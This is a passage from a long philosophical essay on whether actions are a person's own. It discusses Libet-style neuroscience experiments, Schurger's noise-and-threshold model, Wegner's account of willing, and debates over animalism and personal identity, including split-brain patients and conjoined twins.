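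It also means that we can't tell whether a motive is someone's own by looking only at the moment of choice. Suppose a hypnotist gives a gentle man a cruel character overnight, and the next morning the man insults his wife and fully endorses doing so. On Frankfurt's account he is already responsible, but it seems much fairer to blame the hypnotist. If the man is still insulting her thirty years later, after she has wept, left and explained why, and he has had every chance to think about it, he can't blame the hypnotist for all of it.

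## Libet and brain activity before the conscious decision (from 1983)

The theories of Frankfurt, Watson and Velleman are about which motives count as a person's own, and have little to do with when a decision happens. In the early 1980s the physiologist Benjamin Libet tested whether people become aware of wanting to move before or after their brains begin preparing the movement. The brain activity came first, and many people have concluded from this that we don't consciously start our own actions.

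### Libet's clock

Kornhuber and Deecke had discovered in 1965 that a slow build-up of negative voltage on the scalp precedes movements people make at times they choose, sometimes by a second or more. This *readiness potential* is hard to pick out in a single recording, so researchers line up many recordings at the moment of movement and average them.

Libet, Gleason and colleagues (1983), in *Time of Conscious Intention to Act*, tested six college students, one of whom gave recordings too weak to be much use. Each student watched a spot of light circle a small screen every 2.56 seconds, like a fast second hand on a clock. After the first full circle, the student could flex the fingers or wrist of the right hand at any time. In most sessions, the experimenters asked students to let the urge to move appear on its own, without planning the movement. Afterwards, students reported where the spot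 had been when they first became aware of wanting to move. In other series, they reported when they became aware of moving. Each series had 40 movements, and electrodes on the forearm showed when the muscle became active.

| Event | Average time before muscle activity |
| --- | --- |
| Readiness potential begins, in series with some planning | 1,025 ms |
| Readiness potential begins, in most series without planning | 535 ms |
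| Student reports wanting to move | 204 ms |
| Student reports moving | 86 ms |

In most of the unplanned series, the readiness potential began about 350 milliseconds before the reported urge. In five others, it began only 270 milliseconds before the movement. Libet and colleagues concluded that the brain "decides" to start the movement, or at least to prepare it, before the person has any reportable awareness of deciding. They thought a person might still consciously veto the movement in the last 150 to 200 milliseconds, and some students reported urges that they had suppressed. They also said their evidence didn't rule out conscious control of actions that follow deliberation.

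The students' timing reports contained errors. When the experimenters gave them faint pulses on the hand at unpredictable times, the students placed the pulses 47 milliseconds too early on average. They also reported moving before their muscles had become active. These errors are too small to account for the 350-millisecond gap. The order of the tasks also affected the reports, as students placed their urges about 50 milliseconds earlier in sessions where they had already timed their movements.

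The order had a larger effect in some later experiments, which Braun, Wessler and Friese (2021) describe in *A meta-analysis of Libet-style experiments*. People who first practised timing their movements then reported urges clearly earlier than the movement, as Libet's students did. People who began by timing the urge placed it at about the same time as the movement. Perhaps the task partly teaches people to distinguish two moments they would not otherwise separate.

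People have argued over Libet's finding for forty years, but there is not much evidence for it. Braun and colleagues found that the studies as a whole largely agree with his order of events. However, only six of them measured the gap between the brain activity and the conscious intention, and the estimate of its size was very uncertain.

### Predicting left or right

Libet's students chose only when to move. In 2008, Soon, Brass and colleagues also let people choose which of two buttons to press, in *Unconscious determinants of free decisions in the human brain*. They scanned the brains of 14 people and used the data from 12. Each person watched a stream of letters that changed every half second, pressed the left or right button when they felt the urge, and then reported which letter had been on the screen when they decided. Nearly nine times in ten, people said they had decided within the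 second before pressing.

A computer program learned to recognise patterns of brain activity that preceded left and right button presses. In two regions, one at the front of the brain and one towards the back, the patterns gave some information about the choice seven seconds before people thought they had made it. The scanner measures blood oxygen, which responds slowly to neural activity, so Soon and colleagues estimated that the activity came up to ten seconds before the conscious decision.

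The prediction's accuracy was much less impressive than its lead time. A 2013 review, *Timing and awareness of movement decisions*, puts the accuracy at 55 to 60 per cent, while guessing would be right about half the time. *Tracking the Unconscious Generation of Free Decisions Using Ultra-High Field fMRI*, a follow-up with a stronger scanner, reports accuracies of up to 57 per cent.

The previous button press alone predicts the next one about 62 to 64 per cent of the time, slightly better than a scanner does, according to Soon, Allefeld and colleagues (2014) in *Predictive brain signals best predict upcoming and not previous choices*. Critics had suggested that the early brain signals were just left over from the previous choice. If so, the signals should reveal that choice better than the coming one, but the researchers could not read the previous choice from them, so the signals do seem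 to be about the coming choice.

It is still unclear what these signals reflect. They may come from a slight leaning towards one button, which later events often reverse, or the brain may have settled on a button early and the scanner may have measured this badly. An accuracy of 60 per cent fits either explanation, but only the second would mean that the person had already chosen.

### The premise about "I"

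In Haggard and Libet's account of the experiment, whether conscious free will can exist depends on whether the conscious intention comes before or after the brain starts preparing the movement. If the intention came first, it could have caused the preparation. If it came second, "conscious free will cannot exist", because the intention must be a consequence of brain activity and not its cause. But a conscious urge that comes 200 milliseconds before a movement might be both a result of earlier brain activity and a cause of the movement, just as the second runner in a relay takes the baton from the first and hands it to the third.

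Suppose, though, that the conscious mind really does arrive too late. A press release about Soon's experiment, from the German news service idw, describes the resulting view by saying that "it is the brain that makes the decision, not a person's conscious mind". People often go on to conclude that the person didn't make the decision. (The writer Sam Harris later used these findings in his case against free will.) That conclusion needs a premise that usually goes unstated:

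1. My brain starts the act before my conscious mind decides on it.
2. I am my conscious mind.
3. So I did not start the act.

Most accounts of the self discussed so far reject the second premise. If a person is a living organism, the readiness potential is part of that person's own activity. Parfit's causal series includes brain events as well as conscious thoughts, and Freud's whole person includes the unconscious. Groddeck could have taken the experiment as proof that the It had moved the wrist. Locke comes closest to accepting the premise, since he thought nobody could will anything without being aware of it. But he also held that an action belongs to whoever is conscious of doing it, and the students were usually conscious of moving, whatever had happened in their brains half a second before.

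Rejecting the premise doesn't show that the movement was the student's own in the sense that praise and blame require, because a sneeze begins in the organism too. A defender of the argument can therefore replace the claim about what a person *is* with the claim that people own only the actions that their conscious decisions start.

This new premise excludes too much. Practical Ethics' *Who's this 'we', Dr Soon?* (2008) gives the example of saying "sorry" after bumping into someone. People usually say it without deliberating, and the apology might be less honest if they had deliberated first. The post also suggests that people are more responsible for actions they have deliberated about, because more parts of the mind have had a chance to object. That seems generally right, but a man who laughs without thinking when someone falls on the stairs may show more about himself than he does by helping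 a moment later.

The students had also made a conscious decision well before any readiness potential, when they agreed to flex their wrists at some point in each trial. *Why neuroscience does not disprove free will* (2019) argues that intentions formed at the start of the experiment set up the later decision process. *The performance of mind*, published in January 2026, likewise argues that only awareness of the exact timing came late. This is a good but incomplete reply. Bratman would say that the students had a plan and left one detail open, much as someone can decide to leave a party without deciding during which song.

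### Noise and a threshold

The first premise may be false too. In *An accumulator model for spontaneous neural activity prior to self-initiated movement*, Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene (2012) proposed that activity in the motor system drifts up and down all the time, and a person moves when it happens to cross a threshold. In their model, agreeing to move at some point brings the activity closer to the threshold, so a crossing is likely before long. If they are right, the brain has not yet settled on moving when the readiness potential begins.

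The model calculates the level of activity, *x*, in small steps:

change in *x* = (*I* − *kx*)Δ*t* + *cξ*√Δ*t*

Here *I* is a constant upward push, representing the mild pressure to get on with the task, and *k* is the leak, which drains activity faster when the level is higher. Δ*t* is the length of a step, *ξ* is a new random number at each step, usually between −2 and 2, and *c* sets the size of the noise. Schurger and colleagues used *I* = 0.11, *k* = 0.5 and *c* = 0.1, with a threshold of 0.298. Without noise, the push and the leak would balance at 0.11/0.5 = 0.22, which is below the threshold, so the person would never move.

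They used steps of a thousandth of a second, but steps of a quarter of a second are easier to follow. Each step then changes the level by 0.0275 − 0.125*x*, plus 0.05 times the random number. Suppose that the level starts at 0.22 and the random numbers are 1.0, −1.2, 0.4, 0.9 and 0.8:

| Time (seconds) | Push minus leak | Noise | Level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | | | 0.220 |
| 0.25 | 0.000 | +0.050 | 0.270 |
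| 0.50 | −0.006 | −0.060 | 0.204 |
| 0.75 | +0.002 | +0.020 | 0.226 |
| 1.00 | −0.001 | +0.045 | 0.270 |
| 1.25 | −0.006 | +0.040 | 0.304 |

The person moves at 1.25 seconds, when the level passes 0.298. The level had already reached 0.270 twice. It fell back the first time, and the second time another upward push took it past 0.298. At one second, nothing in the model had yet determined that the person was about to move.

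Averaging backwards from the movement would still produce a slow rise. The same would happen with a gambler who bets a pound on each toss of a fair coin and goes home as soon as he is five pounds ahead. One toss before leaving, he must have been four pounds ahead, and two tosses before, three. If we average his winnings over the last twenty tosses of many such evenings, they climb smoothly to five pounds, even though he had no plan to win during those tosses and the coin was fair throughout. The climb appears because we selected the tosses that ended with him five pounds ahead and ignored similar winning runs that stopped short of that.

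The same thing happens in the model because the level changes gradually, so a high level usually follows a fairly high one a moment earlier. If we pick out moments when the level is 0.298, its average *s* seconds earlier is about 0.22 + 0.078*e*^(−0.5*s*), which is 0.249 two seconds before and 0.267 one second before. Counting only the first crossing in each trial makes the final rise steeper. With the sign reversed, this rise in the average looks like a readiness potential.

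Libet and colleagues had considered a model of this kind in 1983. They replied that some change in the brain must still have sent the activity towards the threshold when the averaged potential began, and that this change would be the unconscious start of the act. This doesn't follow, because in the gambler example nothing about the coin changed twenty tosses before he went home.

Schurger and colleagues chose the model's settings to match how long people waited before moving, and found that the same settings also matched the shape of the readiness potential very closely. They also tested a new prediction, that people should respond faster to a signal that comes while their constantly drifting brain activity is near the threshold. They repeated Libet's task but sometimes interrupted it with a click, after which the person had to press the button at once. The voltage was already more negative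 before the fastest responses than before the slowest ones, although nobody could have known that a click was coming.

They said this shows only that the readiness potential *could* reflect random fluctuations. If it does, the brain commits to moving about 150 milliseconds before the button press, close to when their participants reported the urge. The gap that worried people would then mostly disappear. The crossing would still be a brain event and not a conscious choice, so the model won't reassure anyone who accepts the second premise. But if someone has agreed to move at no particular moment, it is hard to see what he loses when noise determines the timing.

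### Choices with something at stake

Few people care who or what decides the timing of a wrist movement. Maoz, Yaffe and colleagues (2019), in *Neural precursors of decisions that matter*, compared choices like this with more important ones. They showed 18 people the names of two charities and asked them to press a left or right key. In some trials the key decided which charity would get $1,000. In others each charity would get $500 whichever key the person pressed.

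People took the important choices seriously. They spent an average of 2.3 seconds on them, compared with 1.0 second on the arbitrary ones. The important choices agreed with people's earlier ratings of the charities 91 per cent of the time, and the arbitrary choices about half the time. The researchers found a clear readiness potential before the arbitrary choices but not before the important ones. They expected this result if noise settles choices that people have no reason to make either way, and the value of the options settles important choices.

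The evidence that important choices involved no readiness potential at all is only moderate. The first analysis was inconclusive, and a second, with a different baseline, favoured no readiness potential by about three to one. People took longer over important choices, but this doesn't seem to explain the result, since the pattern remained when the researchers compared the faster half of the people in the important trials with the slower half in the arbitrary ones. Other unconscious activity may still have shaped the choices. The experiment mainly shows that we can't assume Libet's finding applies to decisions people care about.

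More recent results don't all favour the noise model. Gavenas, Schurger and Maoz (2025), in *Probing for intentions*, found that the early part of the readiness potential does not reflect awareness of preparing to move, which broadly fits that model. But Seghezzi and Haggard (2026), in *Neural Mechanisms of Self-Generated Action Sequences*, recorded 25 people as they solved a puzzle that requires planning several moves ahead. The build-up was more sustained before moves that people had worked out for themselves than before moves they were told to make, and the difference was greatest at the first move. Random drift alone would not explain this effect of planning. *Effects of Incremental Mechanical Load on Readiness Potential Amplitude During Voluntary Movement*, published in January 2026, reports that the potential also grows when people move a heavier load.

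Planning strengthened the readiness potential in the puzzle, but serious choices between charities seemed to lack one. This may be because Maoz's participants pressed the key as soon as they had decided, while someone solving a puzzle can finish planning and then get ready to move.

In another experiment, a device sometimes moved the participant's finger to press the button. Ody, Kircher and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Effects of Self‐Initiated, Externally Triggered, and Passive Movements on Action‐Outcome Processing*, found a negative shift before these movements too that did not differ significantly from the shift before movements participants made themselves. The participants can't have unconsciously decided to make a movement that the device made for them. So at least some of what researchers measure before a movement may come from expecting it.

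The readiness potential therefore probably includes real preparation as well as drift. But preparation isn't yet a decision. In a talk for the Neurophilosophy of Free Will Consortium, a researcher who had once taken these signals as evidence of unconscious decisions described changing their mind because their own group's experiments had shown that people can still abort a movement after a readiness potential has begun.

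### The feeling of willing

The psychologist Daniel Wegner argued that the feeling of consciously willing an action comes from inferring that we caused it, not from perceiving that we did, and that this inference can be wrong. The philosopher Stephen Morris explains that, in Wegner's view, we notice that our apparent decisions go together with matching actions and conclude that the decisions caused them. On this theory, a woman feels that she willed an action if she thought of it just beforehand, the thought fits what she did, and nothing else seems to have caused it.

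Some of his best evidence comes from alien hand syndrome, in which one hand acts without the patient feeling that they are moving it. Some split-brain patients have similar trouble. One man with alien hand syndrome was playing checkers when his left hand made a move he didn't want. He put the piece back with his right hand, and the left hand made the same move again. The movements were well aimed and even followed the rules of the game, but he didn't feel that he was willing them. This feeling can be missing in healthy people too. In the nineteenth century, people at séances sincerely believed that a table was moving by itself, until the physicist Michael Faraday put force gauges under their hands and found that they were pushing it.

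The feeling can also occur without the action, as when someone presses a lift button that isn't connected to anything and feels that she has called the lift. Together, these cases are good evidence that the feeling and the action have partly separate causes.

As the philosopher Eddy Nahmias replied, exceptions like these don't show that conscious will does nothing in normal cases. Memory is fallible too, but one of the two women who seemed to remember locking up the shop really did remember it. The man playing checkers is not a clear example for Wegner, since his right hand put the piece back, apparently because he had noticed the move and didn't want it.

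Morris thinks that Nahmias gives too little evidence that conscious will affects what we do in normal cases. Nahmias appeals to the veto that Libet suggested, but Morris thinks it would be odd if brain activity preceded a conscious decision to move but not a conscious decision to stop. This is a difficulty for anyone who accepts the second premise and hopes that the veto will preserve free will, because if earlier brain activity means that the urge wasn't mine, it should also mean that the veto wasn't mine.

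Nahmias also says that people consciously form general plans, which then influence what they do. Morris replies with an example of two men who plan to rob a bank. As they stand outside, unconscious brain processes make one man go in and the other go home. Morris concludes that neither man acted freely, even if both had consciously formed the plan, because neither controlled what he did at the crucial moment.

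But the example leaves out what those processes were. If a random fluctuation sent the second man home, he was just lucky. If he had glimpsed a neighbour behind the counter and, without thinking about it, was unwilling to frighten her, going home shows something about him, even though he didn't consciously decide to. Libet and colleagues used "unconscious" for any process that a person doesn't experience, so the word covers both the fluctuation and the concern for the neighbour.

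The same goes for the man in the quarrel. His brain was no doubt active before each sharp remark, but it would have been active before an apology too. If his former friend wants to know whether he meant to end the friendship, it won't help to know that the activity began half a second before he was aware of wanting to speak. The friend needs to know what the man was unconsciously aiming at, and a readiness potential doesn't show that.

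## Animalism and the person as an organism (from 1990)

The argument from Libet's experiments that people don't start their own actions relied on the premise that a person is his or her conscious mind. Around 1990 Paul Snowdon, Peter van Inwagen, the Locke scholar Michael Ayers and a few others began to defend the view that each of us is a living animal of the species *Homo sapiens*, which would make that premise false. Snowdon named this view *animalism*. In *An Argument for Animalism*, Olson (2003) lists Plato, Descartes, Locke, Hume and Kant among the philosophers who denied it, though it may sound too obvious to need a defence. He guesses that nine in ten of those writing about personal identity either deny it too or say things that conflict with it.

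### What animalists claim

Animalism is a claim about numerical identity. When a woman sits reading, there is a human organism in her chair, and animalists hold that she *is* that organism, rather than merely having it as her body or coinciding with it.

Animalists can accept that a god or a robot might be a person without being an animal, and that a human embryo is an animal but not yet a person. Olson adds that we may be more than "mere" animals, just as Descartes was more than a mere philosopher because he was also a mathematician and a Frenchman. Most animalists count "person" as a phase sortal, a term that can apply to a thing for only part of its existence, like "teenager". Olson also compares it with "locomotor", which applies to anything that can move under its own power, including garden slugs and ballistic missiles.

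Animalists disagree about whether an organism can outlast its life. Olson and van Inwagen think it can't. On their view, an organism ceases to exist when it stops taking in new matter, building it into itself and expelling what it can't use. Ayers and David Mackie think the animal remains as long as enough of its structure does. If a widow views her husband's body at the undertaker's, Mackie would say she sees her husband, dead, while Olson would say she sees only what he left behind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as a disagreement about what animals are, not about the meaning of the word "dead".

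It makes little difference to responsibility, because a corpse can't be held responsible for anything. On either version, forgetting and changes of character don't affect who someone is. Reid's general is the boy who robbed the orchard, and the man who ended a friendship is the same man twenty years later, even if he remembers nothing of the evening.

### The thinking animal

Olson's main argument for animalism is short. Applied to the woman in the chair, it goes like this:

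1. There is a human animal sitting in her chair.
2. That animal is thinking.
3. She is the one and only thinking being sitting in her chair.
4. So she is that animal.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects its conclusion has to reject a premise. Few philosophers deny that there are human animals. Some have held that nothing can survive the loss of a part, which would rule out organisms, but also most of the other things we might be. Anyone who says the animal exists but can't think has to explain why, given that it has a healthy brain and an education. If the animal does think but isn't the woman, there are two thinkers in the chair. If she is sure that she is the person and not the animal, the animal has the same grounds for believing this of itself, and it is wrong. The animal also fits Locke's definition of a person, so there seem to be two persons in the chair.

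Lynne Rudder Baker accepts that the woman and the animal are different things but denies that they are rivals. She thinks the animal *constitutes* the person, as marble might constitute a statue of an ogre, three metres tall and ugly. The marble would be three metres tall even if it weren't a statue, so the statue gets its height from the marble. The marble would not be ugly if it didn't constitute the statue, so it gets its ugliness from the statue. Baker says that the statue has its height, and the marble its ugliness, *derivatively*. In the same way, she thinks the ability to think of oneself as oneself belongs to the person in her own right and to the animal only derivatively. Pains and simple beliefs belong to the animal in its own right and to the person derivatively, since the animal would have them anyway. On this view, there is only one case of thinking "I" in the chair, just as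 there is only one ugly ogre.

This avoids counting the thought twice, but the comparison is doubtful on the most important point. On Baker's own account, a person begins to exist when a growing human animal develops the ability to think of itself as itself. If the animal brings the person into existence by developing this ability, it is odd to say that the animal has the ability only because it constitutes a person.

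Sydney Shoemaker denies that animals think. He holds that mental states are partly defined by what they cause, and that their typical effects must occur in the being that has them. Suppose that a woman decides to sell her car, and surgeons then move her cerebrum, the upper part of the brain, into another woman's empty skull. Whoever wakes up with that cerebrum will sell the car. Shoemaker concludes that this person must be the woman who made the decision. But no animal moves from one skull to the other, so no animal made the decision. In *Persons, animals, and identity* (2008), he distinguishes "thin" properties, which things in the same place can share, from "thick" ones, which they can't, and counts mental properties as thick.

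If Shoemaker is right, no dog thinks either, at least if a dog is an organism. His principle also looks weaker when applied to other organs. If surgeons transplanted a stomach with a meal still in it, the recipient would finish digesting what the donor had eaten. Nobody would conclude that the donor was never an animal, or that animals can't digest. Shoemaker can reply that digestion isn't a mental process, but then he has to explain why only mental processes must have their effects in a single being.

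### Thinking parts

Late in his life, Parfit came to think that each of us is the conscious, thinking, controlling part of an animal, not the animal itself or something it constitutes. An animal digests by having a stomach that digests, and in his view it thinks by having a part that thinks. Since the animal thinks only through that part, there is one process of thinking and no rival thinker. He regarded "I" as ambiguous because it can refer either to the part or to the whole animal.

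Olson asked whether anyone seriously believes that we are about four inches tall and weigh three pounds. Parfit answers that people already speak loosely about their bodies. A man might say that a car splashed him when the mud touched only his trousers. Similarly, Parfit can say that he is six feet tall because his body is.

Van Inwagen's view gets some support from an objection to Olson's argument. The woman's chair contains a head as well as an animal, and the head seems to be thinking too. If she is the only thinking being there, she must be the head. The same reasoning would show that she is everything from her waist up, or the whole animal except its right leg, and she can't be all of these. An animalist needs some reason to pick the whole animal. Van Inwagen has one, since he believes that living organisms are the only things with parts. If he is right, there are no chairs, and there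 are also no heads or animals minus a leg to compete with the whole animal.

Parfit's solution has its own difficulty, because if we look for the part that does the thinking, it isn't clear why we should stop at the cerebrum. Doing a sum and recognising a face may use different regions, so the woman might change size when she looked up from her accounts, which would be strange. His three adjectives may also pick out different parts. In the quarrel, the man's resolve to end the friendship helped to control what he said, but it wasn't conscious. The resolve therefore seems to be inside him if the person is the controlling part, but outside him if the person is the conscious part. Parfit takes the physical basis of the person to be the cerebrum, which presumably contained both the resolve and the wish to make peace.

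### Transplants and remnant persons

Most people who hear of the cerebrum transplant think that the woman goes with her cerebrum. The animal doesn't, because a detached cerebrum, like a detached liver, is not an organism. If the surgeons leave the lower brain in place, the animal stays behind and keeps breathing, though it is unconscious. Nothing can be separated from itself, so if the woman goes with her cerebrum, she was never the animal.

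Olson replies that in real life, someone who has a woman's memories and character is always that woman, and we care more about these than about her metabolism. So, he argues, we naturally but wrongly assume that she goes wherever they go. He also points out that cases of division, like Parfit's, show that psychological continuity isn't always enough to make someone the same person.

Parfit replies that anyone could defend a bad theory in this way. Someone could claim that people go where their fingerprints go, and that brains seem important only because they normally come with the same fingerprints. We would test this by imagining a brain separated from its usual fingerprints, and we would immediately reject the claim. This shows that Olson can't dismiss the transplant case just because it is imaginary. He can still weigh it against the beliefs that animals think and that each chair holds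 one thinker, which are at least as hard to give up.

Mark Johnston's *remnant person* problem, from 2007, concerns the stage of the operation when the cerebrum is out of one skull but not yet in the other, and a machine keeps it conscious. It can remember its childhood and wonder how the surgery is going, so it seems to be a person. An animalist who thinks that the patient is the body left behind has to explain where this person came from. If the surgeons created it, they did so merely by cutting away the tissue around it. They will also destroy it by giving it a new skull and blood supply, since animalists don't think that the animal who wakes up will share its head with another person. If the remnant person existed before the operation, the patient already contained two thinkers.

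Some animalists avoid this by denying that only biology keeps an animal in existence. Francescotti (2021), in *Animalism with Psychology*, describes Langford's proposal that we can continue through either biological or psychological continuity. This allows us to survive as a cerebrum if the rest of the body dies, but if the body lives there are two candidates and the proposal gives no way to choose between them. Madden thinks that a human animal goes wherever enough of its characteristic capacities go, and follows the dominant path if they divide. The cerebrum carries many capacities that the word "thinking" lumps together, including recognising faces, telling colours apart and telling stories. But the body left behind still grows, sweats, digests and fights infection, and Francescotti doubts that the cerebrum's path would be the dominant one. The capacities are also hard to count, since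 digestion could be treated as one capacity or as many.

### One organism, two agents

Some real cases also raise the question of whether one human organism can contain more than one agent. Surgeons sometimes treat severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the band of nerve fibres that connects the brain's two hemispheres. The left hemisphere controls the right hand and usually speech, and the right hemisphere controls the left hand. In classic experiments, patients couldn't name what only the right hemisphere had seen, but they could draw it with their left hand. More recently, Pinto and colleagues reported patients who could respond with either hand to things on either side, and argued that patients can still act as one agent after the operation.

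Bekir, Hopf and colleagues (2025), in *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy*, found no such unity in three patients after surgeons had completely cut the corpus callosum. One of them, a woman they call TJ, could show where someone had touched her fingers 26 times out of 26 when she answered with the same hand, but only 4 times out of 30, no better than guessing, when she had to point to the matching place on the other hand. When the researchers put an object in her left hand, she said she felt nothing. She also failed to arrange coloured blocks into a simple square with her right hand, and blamed a problem with her vision. Her left hand then made most of the patterns quickly.

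They also tested a man, BT, who still had about a centimetre of the band at the back. They expected him to combine what he saw on the two sides but not what he touched, but he passed every test, scoring 10 out of 10 on touch from one hand to the other. He had the operation about six years before the first tests, so his brain may have had time to reorganise around the remaining fibres. Brain imaging in *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers* also supports this explanation, because it showed his hemispheres still working together much as they do in healthy people.

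Only four patients were tested, and some tests were very short. TJ, for example, tried only two patterns with her right hand. Another patient with a complete cut did the block patterns and hand gestures well with both hands, perhaps because he had practised similar tasks at home. Still, the touch results are hard to reconcile with the claim that these patients respond as one. Bekir and colleagues suggest that Pinto's patients may have used cross-cueing, in which one hemisphere picks up hints from something the other makes the body do.

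A failure to pass on information doesn't by itself make two agents. As *How to Live in the Moment* (2025) notes, philosophers dispute whether split-brain findings show that consciousness is divided, and if so in what sense. TJ presumably agreed to the tests and sat down for them as any patient would. When her left hand built the patterns, the natural description is that TJ built them, although she couldn't have said how. An animalist can accept this easily, because one organism did it. It is harder for Parfit if each hemisphere is a conscious, controlling part, since there might then be two people in TJ and only one in BT, all because of a centimetre of fibre. (Parfit could reply that in such cases it is an empty question how many people there are.)

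Conjoined twins are a more serious problem for animalists. In the rare condition *dicephalus*, twins have two heads on what looks like one body. The American sisters Abigail and Brittany Hensel are the best-known example. Jeff McMahan argues that such twins are two people but only one animal, so they can't both be identical with it. Boyle (2020), in *Conjoined twinning & biological individuation*, agrees that they are one animal, because on leading accounts an integrated whole is a single organism, and the twins form such a whole.

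In 2026 Luzio and Santos argued that the Hensels are a single person with two working brains and a very disunified psychology, a consequence that animalists usually try to avoid. Their view is consistent, but it is hard to believe of two women who can talk to each other and disagree. If one of them made a promise and the other broke it, nobody would say that one person had broken her own promise. An animalist might do better to allow exceptions. Andrew Bailey and Peter van Elswyk suggest reading "we are animals" as a generalisation that exceptions don't refute, just as a three-legged dog doesn't refute "dogs have four legs".

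Ordinary people don't seem to think they have to choose between counting persons and counting organisms. Dranseika, Nichols and Shoemaker (2024), in *The identity of what?*, found that people tend to see dicephalic twins as two persons but one organism, and don't find these answers inconsistent. People also tended to accept both "two persons sharing one body" and "one two-headed person". When there was an obvious reason for counting, they tended to choose the count that suited it. That is sensible, since a doctor working out a dose for one bloodstream and a judge looking for a culprit need to count different things. The studies don't establish what the twins are, because people can find two descriptions acceptable without both being literally true.

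In deciding whose action something is, it matters more that a judge should count the conjoined Hensel twins as two people. Korsgaard argued that we have to become unified agents because each of us has only one body to act with. The Hensels show that sharing a body may require only cooperation. If one sister insults a shopkeeper, the insult comes from the organism they share, but the other sister didn't insult him.

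### Why metabolism doesn't make an act mine

David Shoemaker's *The Stony Metaphysical Heart of Animalism* (2016) raises a similar difficulty about identity over time. Suppose a man punches someone at a party and the host blames him the next day. Animalists say he is the man who threw the punch because the same organism has kept living, that is, breathing, circulating blood and taking in food. None of this seems to explain why the punch was *his*, since the explanation should mention what he wanted, believed and intended. If a theory of identity ought to explain why people own their past actions, the "continuity of meat" is a poor candidate, and a psychological theory looks better.

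David DeGrazia answers that animalism works well enough in the real world. Nobody's memories and intentions last from Monday to Friday unless the organism stays alive, so biological continuity is at least a necessary condition of responsibility. He adds that animalism does better in some cases, because people make plans for what should happen to them if they fall into a coma. Shoemaker agrees that the man had to keep breathing to be around for the host to blame, but argues that breathing only keeps the relevant psychology going. If technology could preserve the psychology without breathing, we would still have the explanation we wanted.

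Marya Schechtman thinks that philosophers have looked at too few of the ways in which people matter to each other. Imagine a woman whose mother has severe dementia. The mother can no longer reflect or answer for anything, so she may not be a person by Locke's definition, but her daughter doesn't need a theory to explain why she still visits. People love infants before they can reason, too. Schechtman therefore defines a person as someone who lives a "person-life", the kind of life that humans typically lead within a culture. Such a life normally begins and ends with the life of an organism, and holding people responsible is only one of the practices that belong to it. (Schechtman herself rejects animalism, and it was Shoemaker who adapted her view to defend it.)

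This account explains the visits better than a theory about memory does, but Shoemaker objects that it gives the same answer to every question. He imagines a small girl who asks why the family dog barks at the doorbell, why he eats that food and why someone has to take him out. Each time, the answer is that he is a dog. That is true, but she was asking about guarding, digestion and bladders. Similarly, it is true that the man who threw the punch is living the same person-life, but it would also be true if he had only sneezed on the victim.

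Olson answers that a theory of identity doesn't have to explain responsibility. Suppose a prince commits a crime and dies during brain surgery. Technicians later build a replica of his body and put his preserved cerebrum into it. Olson thinks the replica isn't the prince, but that it could still be right to hold the replica accountable for the prince's crime. If so, accountability follows psychological continuity, and animalists can leave explaining it to ethics.

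Shoemaker thinks this is on the right track but doesn't go far enough. Someone could agree that psychological continuity sometimes occurs without identity and still insist that it is the main component of identity, because it matters so much. To block this reply, he argues that responsibility doesn't depend on psychological continuity either.

### Owning without being identical

Shoemaker begins with the logical point that ownership holds between someone and an action, while identity holds only between a thing and itself. He then gives examples of people who own actions they didn't perform alone, or at all. If five people rob a bank, each fully owns the robbery, though none of them is identical with the gang. A father who orders his children to smash a neighbour's china owns the smashing, though he didn't smash anything himself.

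Shoemaker needs to show that someone can own a past action without being identical with *anyone* who took part in it, and these examples don't show that. The getaway driver owns the robbery because he drove the car, and the father owns the breakages because he gave the order. If we blame them a year later, we still assume that they are the same men who did those things. To support the stronger claim, Shoemaker has to rely on imaginary cases of division and duplication.

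His argument against psychological continuity is stronger. Suppose a man gradually enters a fugue state, in which his values change completely, and gradually comes out of it. The chain of psychological connections never breaks, but Shoemaker thinks what the man did in the fugue isn't his afterwards. Another man suffers a blow to the head that destroys most of his psychology but leaves the few concerns that led him to do something the week before. Shoemaker thinks this man still owns that action. Owning an action for the purposes of responsibility therefore consists in something like the survival of the particular desires, beliefs and values that produced it.

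Other concerns depend on other relations. If someone breaks a man's wrist and repairs it after he has entered a fugue, the repair is compensation, because the injury was to the animal. In another case, a stab in the brain damages a man's movement and ends his love of cats, and in a fugue he becomes a comedian who makes fun of cats. Curing the brain would compensate him for his clumsiness but ruin his act. Shoemaker argues that if compensation followed identity, the comedian would both be and not be the man who was injured. But this follows only if being the same man guarantees that a repair compensates him. If identity is only necessary for compensation, the comedian can be the same man and no longer want part of what he lost.

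On Shoemaker's account of responsibility, the break is still the man's if he still has the touchy pride that turned him against his friend, whatever he has forgotten, but it may not be his if the pride has gone. This seems right about what the quarrel shows of his present character, but it makes apology hard to understand. People who apologise sincerely have often given up the attitude that led them to act badly. If giving it up meant that the act was no longer theirs, the man would have nothing to apologise for once he could apologise sincerely.

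Gurba (2023), in *Can Views on Personal Identity Be Neutral about Ethics?*, argues against Olson and Shoemaker that no theory of personal identity can be neutral about responsibility, or about whether it is rational for someone to care specially about a particular future person. An apology depends on being able to say "I did it", and someone deciding what to do has to think of herself as the one who will do it. Gurba argues that the same "I" refers to the one who decides, acts and later lives with the results, and to the thing whose survival theories of personal identity are about.

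He is right that "I did it" can't be replaced by "somebody did it whose pride I used to share", but it doesn't follow that whatever keeps a person in existence also makes her actions hers. If a woman signs a lease in March, animalists would say that her metabolism keeps her in existence until October. There is therefore still someone to pay the rent, but she owes it because she signed. Olson can accept all this and still give a biological account of her survival.

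Gurba's objection has more force in the transplant case. Suppose the woman robbed a bank before the operation. If she is an animal, the patient who wakes up with her cerebrum remembers the robbery and feels guilty about it, but would be wrong to say "I did it", because the robber is the unconscious patient in the next bed. Olson may be right that the police should question the patient who is awake, but he has to add that she would be answering for what someone else did.

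## The organism as agent and the extended self (from 1991)

Animalists say that each of us is an organism. Several philosophers and biologists think the living body itself acts, often without conscious direction. They reject the idea that the conscious mind controls the body as a driver controls a car, an idea that someone could hold while accepting animalism.

The French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty argued for this from bodily skill in *Phenomenology of Perception* (1945). A good typist often can't say where the letters are on her keyboard, but she can still hit the right keys. An organist can perform on an unfamiliar organ after a rehearsal too short to memorise its layout. Merleau-Ponty also discusses Schneider, a soldier with a brain injury, who could immediately find the spot where a mosquito was biting him but struggled to point to a part of his body when a doctor asked him to.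 He concluded that the body has a practical grasp of its surroundings that isn't a set of beliefs about them. The typist's mind still decides what to write, but it doesn't direct each finger movement.

### Living things with something at stake

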